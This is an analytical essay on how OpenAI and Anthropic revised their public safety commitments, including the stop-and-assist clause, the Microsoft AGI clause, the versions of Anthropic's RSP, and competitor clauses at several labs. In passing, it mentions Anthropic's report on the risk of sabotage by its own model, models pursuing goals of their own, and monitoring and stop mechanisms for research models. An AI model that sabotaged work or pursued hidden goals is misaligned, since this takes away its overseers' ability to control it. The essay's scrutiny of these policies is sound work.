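OpenAI gave up sharing its research freely before it turned to commerce. In its April 2018 charter, it wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It turned to commerce in July 2019, citing the cost of computing. It wrote that a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license technology to Microsoft instead. OpenAI began selling access to its models the following year. When the Associated Press asked about the application in 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the mission had stayed constant while the way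 of carrying it out evolved with the technology. She added that products help people use AI to solve problems and that many are free.

The publishing and commercial intentions both count as rewritten. OpenAI announced its plan to publish less over a year before Microsoft invested, so it wasn't responding to demands from Microsoft as a shareholder, though it may already have been thinking about future investors. OpenAI itself cited the need for capital as the reason for the commercial change.

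### Nine years of mission statements

Charities describe their mission on a yearly tax form, and the IRS can use the description when it judges whether they still deserve their tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's statements for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
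| 2018 | Cut the sentence about sharing its plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; now aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

Gioino (2026) counts one change too many in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, because Willison's list has six wordings and so only five changes. Her headline, like much of the coverage, was about the loss of "safely". OpenAI used that word only on the forms for 2022 and 2023, although it had mentioned safe AI in some way since 2016. Dropping the words about financial return, which were on eight of the nine forms, was the bigger break with the company's past.

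OpenAI states its mission on its tax form, but the nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes that purpose as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. At least as Delaware understands that purpose, OpenAI didn't remove safety from it by leaving the word off the tax form.

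The forms were also slow to reflect changes at OpenAI. From 2019, OpenAI had investors who hoped for a return, yet it described itself on five more forms as unconstrained by the need for one. According to an open letter by Not For Private Gain (2025), OpenAI said in 2019 that all investors and employees signed agreements putting its obligation to the charter first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Those terms let OpenAI take money without promising a profit, but this defense of its wording became much weaker in late 2024, when OpenAI let investors set conditions on its structure.

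Judging by the tax forms alone, OpenAI turned toward profit in 2024, about five years later than it actually did. The forms also include no reasons for the edits. The statement about financial return counts as rewritten. It was arguably broken between 2019 and 2023, but the agreements with investors make that hard to prove.

### Taking the stop-and-assist clause apart

In the long-term safety section of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists this clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome.

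OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned" in the charter. The natural reading is that a value-aligned project must share the charter's values, which include using AGI for everyone's benefit and not concentrating power unduly. A company that answers to ordinary shareholders or a secret government program might fail that test.

"Safety-conscious" in OpenAI's charter could mean that a lab cares about safety or that it has made its systems safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If OpenAI required a lab to have solved these problems, no rival would qualify, though several might if sincere effort were enough.

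The clause requires both that a rival "comes close" to building AGI and that it does so "before we do". If a rival and OpenAI are both about a year from AGI, the rival has come close, but it's unclear that it has done so before OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so this is an illustration rather than a rule, and OpenAI didn't specify whose estimate of the chance would count.

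The charter's commitment to stop competing with and start assisting a rival close to AGI did not name anyone to decide whether a rival qualified. OpenAI would have to reach that conclusion itself and then work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", which the rival would also have to accept. The rival might not want to share its secrets with OpenAI's staff, and competition law could also be an obstacle. OpenAI has announced no such agreement, and its 2023 talks with Anthropic about merging did not lead to a deal.

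It is also unclear whether OpenAI's directors could consider the cost to investors when deciding whether to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Since 2025 they may consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions, so they would have to ignore that cost unless this counted as a business decision. OpenAI hasn't publicly described which decisions count as safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

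### The argument that the trigger was met

In March 2026 a blog post argued that OpenAI had met the condition in its own charter and should stop competing to build AGI. According to daily.dev's summary, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the argument rests on two facts: Sam Altman's predictions for AGI had moved to roughly two years away, and OpenAI's best models ranked behind those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards.

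The first step doesn't follow, because Altman was predicting when AGI would arrive, whereas the charter's example is about the chance that one particular rival succeeds. As an invented example, suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, made up of a 25% chance that Anthropic builds it first, 20% for Google and 15% for OpenAI. AGI is then more likely than not, but no rival has a better-than-even chance of building it first.

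One defense of the post is that "success" in its example can fairly mean building AGI at all, not necessarily first. If the labs are only months apart, Anthropic's chance of doing that within two years might be nearly 60%. But OpenAI would then probably succeed at about the same time, making it hard to satisfy the condition that the rival gets close "before we do."

The leaderboard step is weaker because leaderboards rank released models, on particular tests or by users' preferences, and a lab's best model may be unreleased. Rankings also change quickly, and a company could hardly close its main business over a ranking that one release might reverse. Six months after the post, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios described as making major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

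In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, dropping out does the most good when the second-place team is close behind the leader. This is a problem for the promise to stop competing, because it's hardest to tell which lab is behind when the two are close.

The argument, as summarized, also leaves out the requirement that the rival be value-aligned and safety-conscious. That might be its easiest gap to fill, since Anthropic's public mission is much like OpenAI's. Even so, OpenAI could answer that only an agreement with the rival would settle the terms, and no such agreement exists.

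So the post doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its word, but it gives OpenAI a good reason to explain how far away the trigger is, which would have been easy. The clause counts as untested, although it's worded so loosely that OpenAI could probably keep it untested for as long as it liked.

### Whether OpenAI removed the promise in April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded rival. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reposted a press comparison that called the new text a 180-degree shift on competition.

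Both were right that Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, made no promise to stop competing or to assist anyone. The comparison's count of references to AGI, 12 in 2018 and two in 2026, is correct. Its complaint that the commitments became vaguer is also fair, since OpenAI wrote "we commit" three times in the charter and Altman never used the phrase.

OpenAI's charter was still on its website on 24 June 2026, and its stop-and-assist clause matched an archived copy from 8 April word for word. Reports that OpenAI had removed the clause treated a new document as a replacement for the charter, but Altman had neither mentioned nor withdrawn the charter.

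The charter also has stronger legal standing than the April principles. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware also announced that the PBC would use those principles. OpenAI and California can end the memorandum only if both consent in writing. The April principles have no such backing, so the charter governs if the two conflict. The certificate of incorporation ranks above both.

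OpenAI might still be able to edit the charter. The memorandum lists changes that need the nonprofit's approval and others that need 21 days' notice to California, and charter edits are on neither list. (The "PBC Delaware charter" on the second list is the certificate of incorporation.) The memorandum identifies the charter by its web address, so it is debatable whether OpenAI has to keep the 2025 wording or can change what it posts there.

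In practice, OpenAI has been citing the newer document. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI wrote that five core principles guide its work. It has not edited the charter since at least March 2019, and the text still contains the line that OpenAI "today" publishes most of its research. OpenAI may have left the charter unchanged because it still stands by all of it, or because hardly anyone there consults it. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it stands by the stop-and-assist clause, and to describe there how it would carry out the clause.

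Altman explained the new principles by saying that OpenAI must update its positions as it learns, and that it had become a much larger force in the world. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. That promise started awkwardly, because OpenAI published this second set of principles without explaining what had become of the first.

Altman's remark that OpenAI might have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience" is about restricting what users can do for the sake of safety, because "resilience" in that text means dealing with the risks of AI. The comparison goes too far when it cites the remark as a sign that OpenAI would put competitiveness ahead of access for everyone.

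The closest thing to a successor clause is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In that case OpenAI would pause alongside others, whereas under the charter it would give up the lead to one of them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence gets and require safeguards before each step up. Unlike the 2018 promise, which was unilateral, this commitment would be conditional.

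The change fits a shift in what Altman says he fears. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and arguing that the only solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. Someone who believes that has a reason to dislike the stop-and-assist clause, since keeping it would mean helping a single project reach AGI first. In 2018 OpenAI seemed to worry more that the first project to reach AGI would be careless than that it would be the only one, though it also warned against concentrated power.

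### The AGI clause

The day after OpenAI published the principles, it announced new terms with Microsoft that ended the AGI clause. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public wording of each version.

In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would get a head start in selling them, OpenAI would get money for computing, and OpenAI's nonprofit would keep AGI itself. Not For Private Gain quotes a 2020 remark in which Altman gave a reason for such a limit. He said a company that succeeded might capture all future value, which was "not okay for one group of investors to have". In 2023 he told Congress that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

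That year the two companies agreed on a very different test, which became public only when The Information reported it in December 2024. Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. A system that outperformed people at most work would still be covered by Microsoft's license if it couldn't earn enough. The original clause protected the public from investors who might own AGI, but the new test let those investors keep access until they could be paid in full.

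In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, which OpenAI could previously make alone. OpenAI presented the deal as preserving the key elements of the partnership. But Microsoft gained rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI, which removed the main safeguard of 2019. Not For Private Gain came to the same conclusion in a table published that November. The table shows the nonprofit losing its governance of AGI and the stop-and-assist clause surviving.

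| Version | Test for AGI | Who decides | What Microsoft gets | What OpenAI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None published beyond the charter's definition | OpenAI's nonprofit board | A license to technology short of AGI | Capital, and sole control of AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | Not public | Access until investors can expect their full return | A distant way out of the license |
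| October 2025 | A contractual definition, not published | OpenAI declares; a panel verifies | Models through 2032, even after AGI; exclusive rights until AGI | An end to exclusivity and, in time, to revenue sharing once it reaches AGI |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | A non-exclusive license through 2032; payments through 2030 whatever OpenAI builds; no more payments of its own to OpenAI | A cap on its payments; freedom to license to others |

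As late as 27 February 2026, the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from those words that the clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this in September, saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026).

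The AGI clause counts as rewritten, though the 2023 change was hardly open. The public it was supposed to protect had no say in any of the changes. Each version had a plausible business purpose. Microsoft had invested billions and didn't want an announcement by OpenAI's board to end its rights, while OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies. It isn't clear from the texts whether the two companies also stopped believing that investors shouldn't own AGI.

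OpenAI's leaders have come to treat AGI as a loose idea. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", welcomed reporters to the AGI era and said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there". If he is right by the charter's definition, no rival can reach AGI before OpenAI, and OpenAI will never have to stop and assist anyone. But Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials didn't show that Astra meets the definition and left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Until April, declaring AGI would have brought in a panel of experts and put Microsoft's exclusive rights at stake. By September it no longer affected the contract, so Brockman risked little by saying it.

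## Clauses about competitors in safety policies

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would make the company more cautious if a careful rival got close to AGI. Several safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the policy's requirements change according to what rival developers do. These clauses usually have the opposite effect, letting a lab relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has had such a clause since 2023, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around the same idea.

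### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's first RSP set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards a model would need at each one. Anthropic committed to stop if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. According to the 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

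Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and security against theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

The threat of a pause was supposed to put pressure on Anthropic's own staff. If a model can't go on sale without its filters, the people who want to sell it have a reason to help build them. In its post announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) said this had worked, because it developed better filters to comply with ASL-3 and began applying the standard in May 2025. It also said it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. So Anthropic kept this part of its promise while doing so was not yet very expensive.

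Anthropic called these commitments conditional because they depended on what its models could do. A dangerous model would need the safeguards whatever other labs did, apart from an exception set out in a footnote. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, the exception was narrow in 2023. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it.

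Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0 (October 2024). The exception had previously applied only when the rival was a bad actor. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It promised that if it did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Other amendments changed requirements that Anthropic had missed or would soon have to meet. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy changelog that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. This broke the rule, though the delay probably did no harm. Version 2.0 then extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one led to rushed work.

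Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied ASL-3. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters. That may be right, but Anthropic changed the standard just before it would have had to meet it.

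None of these amendments removed the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic removed that sentence on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

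The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is small for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. The gap is much larger for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such models make a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require roughly Security Level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, a level meant to stop most state attackers. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log and monitor its internal development, test its models' alignment and publish the results, but it would no longer have to reach Level 4 before going ahead.

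Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out when Anthropic will do more than its plan requires. The appendix's two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The first commitment applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. So if Anthropic is six months ahead, it has promised to wait about six months at most.

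If rivals are level with Anthropic or ahead of it, Anthropic commits to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can. This applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or with one coming soon, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If even one of them cannot, the commitment does not apply.

If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it. But it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

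Appendix A contains no promise to delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, when it has no clear lead and at least one close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic must still keep its minimum protections. It must also explain itself if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing out that rivals pose the same risk anyway, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. The explanation must cover how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic includes this in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months with some redactions.

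Anthropic judges all of this itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trustees can therefore block a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, the most convenient argument for going ahead. But management writes the report, so it decides first whether marginal risk played a major role. The board also only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the veto without the trustees' consent, although the trust elects most of the directors.

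### The revisions up to July 2026

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in under five months. In version 3.1, in April, it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where Appendix A didn't require it. Anthropic said this only clarified a freedom it already had. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with regular clearance, because it wanted to keep some sensitive information to a smaller group.

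The most important revisions for Appendix A concern the definition of "highly capable", which determines when the promises to delay begin. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), one way a model could qualify was if AI progress ran at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. For this test, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research.

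Suppose an index of AI capabilities used to rise by 15 points a year. Other sources of progress are now running out, so the index would rise by only 8 points a year without AI's help, but rises by 16 with it. This passes the doubling test in version 3.1, because 16 is twice 8, but fails the one in version 3.4, which requires a rise of at least 30, twice the earlier rate.

Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress is a sign this hasn't begun. That is a reasonable way to define the danger, but the promises to delay may now take effect later, or never. In both versions, a model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

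### Two cases under the old and new texts

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that doubles the pace of AI research by any definition, Anthropic's security isn't good enough to keep out state spies, and a rival is two months behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have to stop until its security improved, unless it used the footnote. If the rival's security was known to be poor, both the footnote and version 3 would let Anthropic continue.

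The two versions differ when outsiders don't know how good a rival's security is, which is likely, because labs keep the details secret. On a natural reading of version 2.2, Anthropic would have to keep waiting, because it couldn't say that the rival lacked equivalent protections. Under version 3, Anthropic could go ahead, because it has to wait only if it has strong evidence that the rival is careful.

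In the second case, Anthropic is a year ahead of everyone else, and its new model could help a well-funded team create a pathogen worse than COVID-19 but can't automate AI research. Version 2.1 had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program, and models that crossed it needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. Anthropic had never fully defined those safeguards, so under that version it would have had to define them and put them in place before release.

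Under version 3, Anthropic would extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on them. Appendix A wouldn't require a delay, because a model that can't automate research isn't "highly capable" as the policy defines it. Anthropic could still choose to wait, but the policy no longer commits it to waiting in this case. Competition doesn't explain the missing commitment, because in this example no competitor is close enough to overtake Anthropic.

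### What became stronger

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3 at first but became more positive after studying it. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. The footnote made every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle, but Anthropic now promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

Williams and Freund also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to continue. They say no other frontier lab did this in a structured way. Readers can therefore learn that Anthropic considers the risk high even when it goes ahead. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to hide that assessment.

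Another addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic plans to add a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

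Williams and Freund note that these measures are weak because Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or, since version 3.2, if the trust asks for it.

### The argument over version 3

In remarks to TIME quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company no longer felt "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the company's safety policy, if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

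In the race model, whether a pause by one lab does harm depends on how closely the other labs follow one another. Anthropic wrote that a situation in which its rivals would make such a pause harmful "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave three further reasons in its post. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, since RAND describes the level above Level 4 as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

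Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, thinks the whole strategy of specific commitments was a mistake, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. Williams and Freund describe a related argument for the change: a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to deny that the model has crossed it.

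Critics object that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was about to matter, and the timing gives them some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the thresholds in its safety policy, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

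However, crossing the lower threshold would not have automatically led to a pause. Anthropic would have had to argue that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own, and it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The timing is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid deciding whether its models had crossed an unclear line than that it wanted to avoid an imminent pause.

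Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. He also thanks the company for announcing the change in advance. By the definitions used for other promises, Anthropic rewrote this one rather than broke it, because it openly changed the text before acting against it. That distinction may be little comfort to someone who joined Anthropic because of the promise to pause.

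Williams and Freund are less troubled, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and partly because the footnote had always made the promise conditional. But they add that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. So the footnote is a good defense against the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, but it does little to answer the charge that Anthropic exaggerated how binding the promise was.

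They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the footnote, it would have had a reason to claim that its own models added little risk. Version 3 keeps much of this problem, since Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals. The main improvement is that the directors and trustees must now approve that argument.

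Competition also can't explain everything Anthropic left out. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability. Neither would have reduced its lead much. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz calls version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

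The most serious harm may be the effect on regulation. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was real, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk and then carries on probably wouldn't have the same effect. Williams and Freund also argue that if the real problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has since done more of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors.

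It is harder to tell whether version 3 led other labs to weaken their policies. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. OpenAI has since announced a rewrite of its framework, but it gave its own models' growing capabilities as the reason.

### OpenAI's clause and its counterparts at other labs

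In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

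In some ways OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy. It applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's duty to wait can end because a rival is about to build one. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay ahead of the careless rival on safety. There is also a good case for such a clause, since withholding a dangerous capability from OpenAI's customers protects nobody if it is already available to anyone.

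A promise to stay slightly safer than the least careful lab permits a large drop in safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 40. OpenAI could go down to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met. According to AiNews, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership.

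OpenAI may soon change the clause. On 18 August 2026, it said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, but still linked to the 2025 version.

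In November OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including training without internet access and a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). It is unclear whether these safeguards are part of the new framework, or whether OpenAI will keep its competitor clause.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* to present some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and to warn that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. Anthropic moved close to this position a year later.

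Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) defines risk partly by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model may no longer count as dangerous, without Meta having to amend the framework. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets some numerical limits that don't vary with what rivals do. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test.

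The table compares the two labs with the most explicit clauses.

| Policy | Trigger | What the lab may or must do | What it must disclose | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Its case for regulation, to the US government | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or loses its lead | Regular Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
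| Anthropic, since February 2026 | All close rivals with such models are careful | Must match them, and delay until it can | Regular Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A close rival is careless | May go ahead with its minimum protections | A comparison with rivals, if it relies on one | The same two, plus the board and the trust if the comparison is important |
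| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, but must stay more protective | A public announcement | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice |

No lab is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't, because its clause requires an announcement. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, because Appendix A doesn't require the company to announce when a condition starts or stops applying, so outsiders might learn of it only from a later Risk Report. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, Amodei called the decision proactive (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). That sounds more like a use of the company's general freedom to pause than of any condition in Appendix A. Google and Meta would probably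 never need to invoke such a clause, since they already compare themselves with others when they apply their policies.

### Duties a lab cannot delete

Some of what labs once promised voluntarily is now law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

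A lab can't remove these duties by editing its own policy, but it can choose which document they apply to. Anthropic deals with them in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and still describes the RSP as voluntary. Similarly, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for its duties in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The governance framework covers OpenAI's released models, but internal ones only in some cases.

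California's attorney general might therefore be able to enforce only the legal document, and both labs put their competitor clauses in the voluntary one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a developer to pause at any particular capability, so Anthropic's board could delete Appendix A and still comply with both laws. The AI Act gives a lab the least room to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse, because the duty to reduce systemic risk has no exception for companies whose competitors are less careful.

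## What emails, testimony and the courts show about OpenAI

Private emails and sworn testimony sometimes include unflattering reasons for a policy change that labs rarely put in the policies they write for the public. Much of this material about OpenAI has come out, mainly because its co-founder Elon Musk sued it in 2024 and each side had to hand over old messages. Each side then chose which messages to publicise, and both had commercial reasons to choose carefully, since Musk owns a rival lab, xAI, and OpenAI was defending its business.

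### The founders' emails

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, its founders agreed that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, according to a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he feared what would happen if it won.

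The emails also show that at least two founders expected early on that OpenAI would not always share everything. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing was the right strategy for the time being and helped with recruiting. Musk replied "Yup". Eight months later OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it intended to make its research freely available, which was true at the time, although both men already expected that to change.

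OpenAI's founders had trouble working out how much money they needed. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI says it raised about $130 million in donations. By December 2018 Musk was telling its leaders that even several hundred million wouldn't be enough and that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

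In 2017 the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that these terms could give him absolute control over AGI, which was what he feared from DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Musk answered the same day that he'd "had enough" and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

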